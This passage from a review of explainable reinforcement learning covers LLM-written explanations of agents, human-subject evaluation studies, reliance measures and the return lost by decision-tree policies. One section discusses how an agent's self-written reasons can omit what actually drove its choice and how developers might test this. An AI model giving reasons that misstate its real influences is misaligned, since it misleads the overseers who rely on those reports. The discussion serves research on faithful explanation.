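| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

Tree search helped the large model most, while the two smaller models gained more from fine-tuning, apparently because they judged their own drafts poorly. When a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, criticized and scored the drafts instead, the soundness of the smallest model's explanations rose from 1.00 to 2.00. With prompting alone, o1-preview scored 2.00 on everything, so these games are too easy to separate strong models. Each average comes from only 15 states per game, over three runs.

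A perfect "fidelity" score would still not establish faithfulness, because the language model is given the list of important features and the score measures whether it used the list correctly. The researchers did not change the spacecraft's angle and check whether the agent fired a different engine. If Integrated Gradients ranks the features wrongly, an explanation that repeats the ranking will get a perfect score even though it is wrong about the agent.

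The scoring rules also favour explanations that make the agent's actions look sensible. An explanation that contradicts the agent's objective gets 0 for soundness, which automatically makes its fidelity score 0 too. Suppose the delivery robot took a pointless detour because the paving was dark, and a language model wrote this as its explanation. The explanation would be true and very useful to the developer, but it would probably score 0 under these rules. "It took the long route to avoid slipping" would score higher. In tree search, the model is also instructed not to criticise the agent's action, and fluency accounts for up to two of the six points that decide which draft is kept.

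Language models did not solve the problem of scoring either. Three of them voted on the soundness of 198 Lunar Lander explanations and matched the experts 76.3 per cent of the time. The experts had rated 148 explanations as fully sound, so giving every explanation full marks would have matched them 74.7 per cent of the time. The models did recognise about two thirds of the 38 unsound explanations, all of which would have been missed that way. But they identified only one of the 12 borderline cases, and they tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly right.

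### Explaining failures without seeing the policy

The language models in that comparison at least received information from inside the agent. In the 2026 workshop paper *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 only a record of how an agent had failed. For Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, the record contained the last two states and the action between them. For Lunar Lander, it contained the states, actions and rewards of the last 50 steps.

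The researchers collected 47 failures from the first game and 44 from the second. GPT-5 graded the explanations, and for correctness it compared them with an explanation written by a person. One of the researchers read the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable. GPT-5 scored highest on most measures, but the researchers warn that the grading may have favoured it because it graded its own explanations as well as those of the other models.

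To test whether the models relied on what they already knew about Lunar Lander, the researchers removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing each state. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 then gave less correct explanations, although these were more concise and at least as helpful by GPT-5's grading. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. The differences were fairly small, and the researchers doubt that these changes hid the game completely.

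The lower correctness suggests that two of the models drew on memory. Knowing the game isn't a fault in itself, since a person would also explain a crash better if they knew what the numbers meant. The more basic limitation is that neither version of the test included the policy. A record showing that the spacecraft tilted too far and fired the wrong engine can't show whether the agent ignored the tilt, misjudged it or had learned a bad habit from something else. The grades therefore measure how well the models describe failures, and a model can describe a failure correctly but be wrong about what caused the agent's choices.

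Giving a language model more records may not be enough. Belouadah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which language models struggled to work out agents' policies or intentions from past behaviour. Another approach they describe turns the policy into a decision tree and gives the language model the relevant part. This gives the model more information about the agent, but its explanation will repeat any mistakes in the tree, including the wetness rule that fits 98 per cent of the robot's trips.

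None of these three studies tested whether an explanation stayed faithful when a system rewrote it for a different audience. Researchers could check this in the campus system by asking people to predict the robot's route from the porter's version and from the engineer's. The two versions may differ where the porter's leaves something out, but if they lead to opposite predictions in a situation both are meant to cover, at least one is wrong about the robot.

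### Agents that write their own reasons

Some agents are themselves language models, or contain one, and can write reasons for their decisions. Belouadah and colleagues mention HighwayLLM, in which a language model works with a trained driving agent, predicts the next points on the car's path and writes a reason for each prediction. Such a system may still need a separate explanation, even though the same model produces the path and the reason. Writing about a decision is a different task from making it, and the model could do that task well without reporting what determined the decision.

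A language model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before it. If the delivery robot ran on such a model and chose the long route before writing "because the path is wet", the sentence could not have influenced the choice. Writing the sentence first would make that influence possible, but the model might still have reached the same decision from the camera image alone.

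A developer could investigate this in three ways, each with a weakness. One is to show the robot dry, dark paving. If the robot still goes around and writes that the path is wet, the stated reason is false about the path and is probably not why it went around. But the robot might have misclassified the dark paving as wet, and then its explanation would be a faithful report of a mistake.

She could also edit the reasoning, changing "the path is wet" to "the path is dry" before the robot chooses. If the route rarely changes, the sentence probably had little effect on the choice. But the camera still shows a wet path, and the model may ignore an edit that conflicts with the image.

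The third method is to add a cue that should not matter, such as a note in the delivery instructions saying that the dispatcher expects the long route. Suppose the robot takes the long route on 20 of 100 simulated trips without the note and on 70 of 100 with it, in the same conditions. The note then accounts for roughly 50 of the detours. If the robot's written reasons mention only rain, they omit a cause that the developer knows about. If they do mention the note, they pass this test, but they could still omit other influences that she never thought to add.

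A second language model might then shorten the robot's reasoning for the courier at the door. It could drop the dispatcher's note as unimportant, even if the robot had mentioned it. The developer would have to compare the courier's version with the robot's behaviour to find such errors, because comparing it with the written reasoning would only show whether it summarised that reasoning accurately.

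## Measuring whether people understand and act better

A faithful explanation can still fail to help the person who receives it. The delivery robot's supervisor may read that the robot took a detour because the paving was dark, find the explanation helpful, and then approve the next pointless detour. Only a test with people can reveal this problem, and such tests are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of the 18,254 papers they collected included a human study. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on learned agents and report that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

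### Asking people and watching them

The easiest method is to ask people to rate their satisfaction with an explanation, their confidence in their own answers or their trust in the agent, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. These ratings can differ. For example, a supervisor may trust a robot but dislike its explanations and have no confidence in her own guess about its next turn.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should also observe what people do. They define the actionability of an explanation as its ability to affect human behaviour. The table applies their proposed measures to the robot.

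| Measure | What the supervisor does | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the next turn | Explanations of single decisions | Some turns are easy to guess, and one turn reveals little about a long trip |
| Sub-goal | Says what the robot is trying to do over the next few minutes | Explanations of a stretch of behaviour | Nobody has an agreed way to establish the right answer |
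| Goal | Picks the robot's overall aim from a list | Explanations of long-term behaviour | It needs several agents trained on different rewards |
| Changed state | Finds a change that would alter the action | Knowledge of what triggers the action | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computing |
| Task score | Completes deliveries with the robot | Practical help | A team can score well without an explanation |
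| Conflict | Tries to keep out of the robot's way | Coordination | Conflicts are hard to define and count |
| Time | Answers or works as fast as she can | Explanations that are quick to read | Times vary for many other reasons |

Prediction tests also limit what an explanation may contain. A sentence that states the agent's next turn can't be used in a next-action test, and a counterfactual explanation often gives away the answer to a question about changed states. Readable policies pose a less obvious version of this problem. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people were shown scenes from the arcade game Ms. Pacman with a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. They could answer by following its branches, so the test measured whether they could read the tree, not what they would remember about the agent.

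A test of actionability has to record whether an explanation changes the supervisor's behaviour for the better, because an explanation that persuades her to approve bad routes also changes her behaviour.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried out the goal test with 100 people recruited online. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The agents learned with the same algorithm for 10 million steps but received different rewards:

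- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included the last goal to test whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player, as developers must do when looking for faults.

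Participants saw a scene from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which were a video of what the agent had done from a similar moment in its training, the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps (in words and a chart), a sentence describing the next action, and a SARFA saliency map.

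| Explanation | Correct goals | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 57% of 271 answers | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% of 180 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% of 220 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% of 188 | 3.23 |

Only the video helped people do clearly better than guessing for every goal. It worked best for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5 per cent), which people often mistook for the hunter.

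The expected rewards mainly helped people identify one of the four goals. People identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged about 30 per cent on the other three. It was the only agent with negative expected rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone.

People who saw descriptions of the next action recognised the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time, but they also chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers. Someone who chose it that often without learning anything from the explanation would still be right about 36 per cent of the time when it was the true goal. The study had no group without explanations, so we don't know which goals people favour anyway. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve as such a baseline. Expected rewards did only modestly better than that baseline's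 28.7 per cent.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Sixty-seven people got at least one of their four questions right and five got three or more, almost exactly what guessing would produce. With the video, 91 people got at least one right and 44 got three or more. But SARFA explains a single move, and the chess players mentioned earlier solved more puzzles with it than without it, so its failure here suggests only that it is poorly suited to identifying a long-term goal.

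People were often overconfident. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 47 per cent of their answers, although those answers were no better than guesses. With descriptions of the next action, only 20.8 per cent of very confident answers were right. With the video, confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones.

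People's ratings after using each kind of explanation were also a poor guide to how accurately they identified goals. They rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the next action, but identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. The expected rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in people's ratings of confidence, ease and understanding.

Towers and colleagues also tried to predict people's accuracy from their age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and the game. Together, these traits accounted for 22 per cent of the variation, and the researchers conclude that none of them predicted performance. The 22 per cent may itself be partly due to chance, because they fitted several traits to only 100 people. People who spent longer on the questions did somewhat better (r = 0.325).

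The study checked at the start that people understood the task but had no later attention checks, which the researchers say they would add. Careless answers would pull accuracy for every method towards 25 per cent and weaken any link between ratings and accuracy. Four questions per method also give a very rough measure of each person's accuracy. The true link may therefore be stronger than it appears, but inattention doesn't easily explain why people rated two such unequal explanations almost the same.

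### Explanations with nothing in them

Ratings would be especially misleading if people were satisfied with explanations that contain no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles, in which a computer recommended the right move after a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help.

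Each puzzle's score was 1/√(moves × seconds). Someone who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds scored 0.129, and someone who found them in 48 seconds scored 0.102.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the empty group (p = .024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. In the survey, there were no significant differences between groups in people's satisfaction with the practice (p = .504), their satisfaction with the agent (p = .851) or their ratings of how much the explanations helped (p = .213). A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that the wording made no difference. Measuring only how people did in practice, while they had help, would have been more misleading, because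 the empty group scored highest there and did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = .024).

The evidence is thin, though. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people did not finish, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They discarded a similar share from each group, but only 70 people remained.

The same team ran a larger experiment, with attention checks, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. An actionable explanation might say that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments, while an empty one said that the recommended age would produce the most benefits. In the test, people who had received actionable explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years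 for those given empty explanations (p = .0025) and 2.87 years for those given no explanation (p = .073). The actionable and empty groups were about equally satisfied with the agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who agreed that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39), while enjoyment of the agent had almost no relation to errors (r = −0.07). This suggests that specific questions predict performance better than general ones. But participants had seen their test errors before they answered, so they may have been reporting their results.

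Neither experiment set out to explain a learned policy. The researchers wrote the explanations, the chess paper doesn't describe training an agent, and the pension answers came from an online calculator. The results show that people can be satisfied with uninformative explanations and that useful ones can teach them a task, but not that people came to understand an agent.

### When the advice is wrong

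The chess and pension advice was always right. The robot's isn't, and its supervisor is there to catch the exceptions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that judged whether meals were high in fat and was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people made their own decision after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation.

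| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred after deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

There was no difference in the prediction test, and people who made their own decisions preferred the format with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting forces people to study an explanation, which they can skip when making a decision. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while deciding, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. The AI followed a script, so the experiment is better evidence about methods of evaluation than about how these formats would perform with a learned agent.

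Researchers who study advice from AI often call inappropriate compliance over-reliance, and they call the opposite mistake, rejecting right advice, under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured them. In 20 of these, people made a decision, saw the advice and then had a chance to change their minds. This reveals whether the advice influenced them or they would have agreed with it anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for the cases where the person and the adviser initially disagree:

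- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share in which they switch.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which they keep their answer.

Suppose the supervisor first picks the wrong route on 20 deliveries where the robot is right, and switches to the robot's route on 15 of them. On ten others, she is right and the robot is wrong, and she keeps her route on six. Her scores are 75 and 60 per cent. A supervisor who always switched to the robot's route would score 100 and 0 per cent.

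An explanation that makes people agree more often will lead them to follow more right advice, but may also lead them to follow more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. But there was no sign that the effect differed for wrong advice, so the explanations may only have made people more willing to agree.

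### What ratings are good for

Ratings still have some value, because the supervisor can switch the explanations off, and a display that would have improved her decisions can't help once she has. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) notes that disappointed expectations can be the main reason people reject a new technology. A task score from an hour-long laboratory session would not predict such a rejection.

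An explanation can also be meant to build trust. Porters may refuse to share a corridor with a robot that has never hit anyone. Asking them is a reasonable way to find out whether an accurate account of how it stops would reassure them, as long as someone also checks that their trust matches the robot's record.

Ratings can show drawbacks that don't appear in performance scores. In the cooking experiment described earlier, Fernandes and Sardinha found that spoken explanations weakened people's bond with the agent compared with text, although scores were about the same. Sometimes the two measures agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more prediction questions correctly with a new type of explanation and also rated it higher.

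Using ratings as a substitute for a test causes problems. Gyevnar and Towers warn that answers can depend on how a question is worded and who is answering. Questions on the same scale may also measure different things. Fernandes and Sardinha calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer the questions on a scale consistently. It was 0.41 for their two questions about trust and −0.08 for perceived safety.

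People can also trust an agent for bad reasons. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias. A supplier who judged explanations only by how much people trusted the model would choose the misleading ones.

### A test for the robot's supervisor

Suppose the campus wants to know whether telling supervisors that the robot responds to dark paving helps them catch pointless detours. The following experiment would give a useful answer:

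1. **Task.** In a simulator, each participant supervises 40 deliveries. She sees a picture of the junction, the recent weather and the delivery deadline, and picks a route. She then sees the robot's proposal and makes a final choice. She earns money for good choices but gets no feedback until the end.
2. **Wrong advice.** Twelve of the proposals are wrong. All are real mistakes by the trained policy, which proposes the long route when the path is dry but dark. The other 28 include wet days when the long route is right, so a participant can't do well by rejecting every detour.
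3. **Control conditions.** The researchers assign people at random to three groups. One sees only the proposal. Another also sees an empty sentence, "This is the best route for this delivery." The third sees the real explanation, such as "It chose the long route because the short one looks dark." The empty sentence shows how much of any benefit comes merely from having something to read.
4. **Exclusions.** The researchers include attention checks and decide before the experiment whose data they will discard.
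5. **Retest.** Two weeks later, participants supervise 20 new deliveries without explanations. Some go through a new courtyard where the stone stays pale when wet, so the robot wrongly proposes the short route. A participant who has learned that the robot responds to darkness can anticipate this mistake. One who has only learned to distrust detours can't.

The main result is the share of wrong proposals that people reject, reported with the share of right proposals they accept. Participants rate their confidence after each decision, and rate their satisfaction and trust before they learn their results. In the last five deliveries of the first session, the two groups that get a sentence can turn it off. Their choice is better evidence of whether they would use the sentence than their answer on a questionnaire.

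Committing to a route before seeing the proposal may itself improve people's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people did best with this procedure. The retest should therefore show people the proposal immediately, as they would see it in the real control room.

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose people reject half the wrong proposals without an explanation, and the campus would pay for a system that raised this by 15 percentage points. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number needed in each group is

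n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.15² ≈ 53

The 2.24 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, split between two comparisons (the real explanation against no explanation and against the empty one). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of that size. If a quarter of participants don't return for the retest, the researchers need to recruit 71 per group, or 213 in all. To detect an improvement of 10 points, they would need to recruit 477 in all. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average.

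Few campuses employ 213 robot supervisors, so most participants would have to be other people trained for the task. Twenty of those 22 experiments also relied on novices. A smaller follow-up with working supervisors could check whether they make the same kinds of mistakes as the trained participants.

### How the measure can change the winner

The experiment could produce results like these, which are invented:

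| Measure | No explanation | Empty sentence | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Seconds per decision | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Right proposals accepted | 80% | 92% | 85% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 50% | 35% | 68% |
| All decisions correct | 71% | 75% | 80% |

People are most satisfied and most likely to accept good advice when they get the empty sentence, fastest when they get no explanation, and best at catching mistakes when they get the real explanation.

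The last row is not enough to settle the matter, because its figures depend on how often the robot is wrong. In the experiment, 30 per cent of the proposals were wrong. If only 2 per cent were wrong on the real campus and people behaved in the same way, they would decide correctly 91 per cent of the time with the empty sentence and 85 per cent with the real explanation. The empty sentence makes people agree with the robot, which usually works well when the robot is nearly always right. On these figures, the real explanation leads to more correct decisions only if the robot is wrong more than 17.5 per cent of the time.

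That calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally. This is roughly fair for the delivery robot, since an unnecessary detour loses 2 points of reward and overriding a necessary one loses 2.5. For a self-driving car, approving a dangerous manoeuvre could be far worse than rejecting a safe one. If wrongly approving were four times as bad, the real explanation would be the better choice whenever more than about 5 per cent of the proposals were wrong.

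## What explainability costs in task performance

If the campus wants its supervisors to be able to read the delivery robot's policy, the developer could replace the neural network with a small decision tree, so that every choice of route follows from a few questions about the path and the parcel. The robot might choose worse routes, because a small tree may not be able to make all the distinctions the network makes. This loss in the robot's return is separate from the time people spend reading explanations, which slowed down the expert builders in Minecraft.

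### Two parts of the gap

The cost of readability is the return of the best available policy minus the return of the best policy in a readable class, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves. (A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it names an action.) Researchers can rarely measure this cost, because they don't know what the best policy in the class is. They usually report the gap between a neural policy and whatever readable policy their training method found:

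reported gap = (J_best − J_class) + (J_class − J_found)

J_best is the return of the best available policy, J_class is the return of the best policy in the readable class, and J_found is the return of the readable policy the researchers obtained. J_best − J_class is the return lost by restricting the policy to the readable class, and J_class − J_found is the return lost because training did not find the best policy in that class.

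As before, the long route at the robot's junction is worth 3.5, and the short route is worth 1.0 when wet and 5.5 when dry. Now suppose it rains on 3 days in 10 and 1 parcel in 10 is urgent. The long route would deliver an urgent parcel too late, so it is worth only −4.5 for those parcels.

| Policy (invented figures) | Average return |
|---|---|
| Long route if the path is wet and the parcel is not urgent, otherwise short | 4.83 |
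| Long route if the path is wet, otherwise short | 4.66 |
| Always the short route | 4.15 |

If the readable class allows only one question, the second policy is the best it contains. If training produces the third policy instead, the reported gap is 0.68, but only 0.17 of it comes from the one-question limit. Better training would recover the other 0.51. Treating the whole gap as the performance loss due to readability would therefore overstate that loss by a factor of four.

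The reported gap can also be too small. Researchers don't usually know J_best either, so they use the performance of the neural network they have instead, and a weak network makes any readable policy seem to lose less performance than it does.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

The simplest way to turn a network into a tree is to record the network's trips and fit a tree to its actions. But the tree's first mistake may take the robot somewhere the network never went, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER, a widely used method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoids this by letting the tree drive while the network corrects it:

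1. The network makes some trips, and the system records each state and the network's action there.
2. The system gives each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the network expects from that state. The weight is what the worst action would cost.
3. It draws a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
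4. The new tree makes the next trips. The network labels every state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken itself.
5. The system adds these examples to the old ones and repeats the process from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that did best in testing.

HIGHLIGHTS uses the same quantity to choose scenes for a summary, so the wet junction again scores 2.5 and the fork between two almost equal dry paths scores 0.1. If the robot passes both equally often, the junction appears in the training set 25 times as often as the fork. As in HIGHLIGHTS, one terrible action can give a state a high weight even if no tree would choose that action.

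The weighting makes the tree much smaller. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together). DAgger, an older method that also lets the student act but counts all mistakes equally, needed 7,967.

### Why a closer copy can earn less

Bastani and colleagues prove that the return a tree loses, compared with the network, is a sum over the states the tree visits. Each state contributes the network's value for its own action minus its value for the tree's action. The loss therefore depends on how much each mistake costs as well as how often the tree makes one. Here are two invented trees:

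| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the network | 99% | 95% |
| Cost of each wrong action | 20 | 0.1 |
| Average loss per decision | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |

Tree A might make mistakes only at the top of a flight of stairs, and tree B only where two dry paths are almost equally good. Tree A has the higher fidelity but loses 40 times as much.

Bastani and colleagues give a more extreme case. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is down a side turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The teacher goes left and takes the turning. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. Its fidelity approaches 100 per cent as the corridor gets longer. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but loses only the small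 difference between the two rewards.

### Finding the best possible small tree

To separate the two parts of the gap, researchers need to know the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) computes this tree for small tasks. Its method, OMDT, turns the search into a large optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the tree's questions and actions. A solver keeps improving the tree and calculates an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When the tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

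They allowed three levels of questions, which means at most seven questions and eight leaves. They gave the solver two hours for each run. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best policy of any size. The last two columns are derived from the scores.

| Task | OMDT | VIPER | Lost to the size limit | Lost by VIPER's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 (proved best) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
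| XOR | 1.00 (proved best) | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 0.96 (proved best) | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 0.95 (proved best) | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.68 (not proved) | 0.19 | At most 0.32 | At least 0.49 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.43 (not proved) | 0.80 | At most 0.20 | Unknown |

On the smallest Frozen Lake, VIPER's tree falls short of the best policy by 0.33. Little of that gap comes from keeping the tree small enough to read, because a tree of the same size could have recovered almost all of it. In the XOR task, the right action depends on two conditions together, and neither is informative alone. The standard tree-building algorithm chooses one question at a time, so it has trouble finding a useful first question.

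Frozen Lake shows a different problem with copying. On the 12 × 12 board, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side, using a policy too complex for a small tree. VIPER's tree used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there, although the tree itself hardly ever reached that side. Too few leaves remained for it to avoid the holes on the left. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the expert.

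Vos and Verwer found small trees that came close to the best policy in 8 of their 13 tasks, and concluded that small environments have no trade-off between performance and interpretability. The solver ran out of time in the other five, so the size limit may lower performance less than the scores suggest. This is certain for one of the five, noughts and crosses, where VIPER found a much better tree than the solver did.

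OMDT needs the exact probability of every transition, which nobody could list for a robot with a camera. The largest of these tasks had 2,424 states.

### Training the tree itself

If copying wastes a small tree's capacity, the developer could instead train the tree directly on rewards. This is difficult because networks learn through many tiny adjustments, but a tree's output changes in jumps. Changing "is the wetness above 0.5?" to "above 0.51?" usually has no effect, but occasionally sends the robot down a different branch.

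Some researchers train a soft tree, which follows every branch to some degree, and then harden it so that each question leads down only one branch. Hardening can make the tree perform much worse. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) show that a soft tree's score at balancing a pole on a cart fell from 500 to 128 after hardening.

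SYMPOL uses an ordinary hard decision tree to choose actions from the start of training, so the tree a person reads is the same one whose actions produced the rewards. It treats the tree's abrupt splits as smooth only when calculating how to adjust the tree. A separate neural network estimates values during training, but the finished agent acts without it.

The next table compares SYMPOL's average returns with those of trees extracted from a network by a simplified version of VIPER. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

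| Task | SYMPOL | Extracted, 5 levels | Extracted, 8 levels | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Lava grid (LavaGap) | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

Across the tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning. The extracted trees averaged 60.3 nodes with five levels and 291.6 with eight. SYMPOL's tree scored as well as the network on cart-pole and almost as well on mountain car. It beat the network on a grid that the agent has to cross without stepping in lava. Marton and colleagues think trees suit tasks like this, in which the agent must recognise which object is in which square, better than tasks governed by physics. In Lunar Lander, the tree scored almost 300 points lower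 than the network.

Direct training isn't always better than extraction, though. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces another direct method, DTPO, and describes it only as competitive with VIPER. In 4 of the paper's 17 environments, one of the tree methods outperformed the neural networks.

### Larger trees and harder tasks

A bigger tree can make more distinctions. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks trained on ten tasks:

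| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 94 | 94 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 262 | 236 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Performance losses are by far the largest in the last two tasks, in which simulated robots learn to walk or run. Ringer and Tokic attribute these losses to the limit on the number of leaves, but they didn't search for the best tree of that size, so poor training could also be responsible.

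They suggest that the tree did better than the network in Lunar Lander because the network was overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its training. But Marton and colleagues' network scored 241 in that game, slightly more than the tree, so the apparent gain from readability probably came from comparing the tree with a weak network.

The percentage of performance a tree loses relative to its network can be misleading, as the half-cheetah results show. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, only 4 per cent less than their network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 44 per cent less than its network, but it still outperformed Bastani and colleagues' tree with about a fifth as many nodes. Bastani and colleagues' percentage loss was smaller mainly because their network was much weaker. This comparison is rough, since the two groups may have used different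 versions of the simulator.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their method runs the tree, counts how often the agent reaches each node, and removes the least-visited nodes. If the return falls too far, the method puts them back and tries a smaller batch. It needs this check because some rarely used nodes are essential, such as one that keeps the delivery robot off the stairs.

In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, but a tree with 32 leaves had a return of 206. That tree had only 63 nodes but achieved 78 per cent of the network's return, which suggests that poor training caused much of SYMPOL's loss in the game. The evidence is weak because the two versions have different controls. The scores also varied so much between landings that the best of many pruned trees may have been partly lucky.

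Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied neural network policies into about 40,000 simpler ones, which took the form of linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that combine several features in each test, and very small neural networks. The copies nearly always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games.

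No policy class was best in every environment. A tree gave the best balance of return and simplicity in Pong, and a small neural network did so in Lunar Lander. No policy in the collection could solve the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 in Pong.

In this comparison, an agent can "solve" a task and still perform worse than a neural network. The threshold for half-cheetah was 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network earned. Kohler and colleagues also lowered some of the standard thresholds because they found them too restrictive.

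### Policies written as programs

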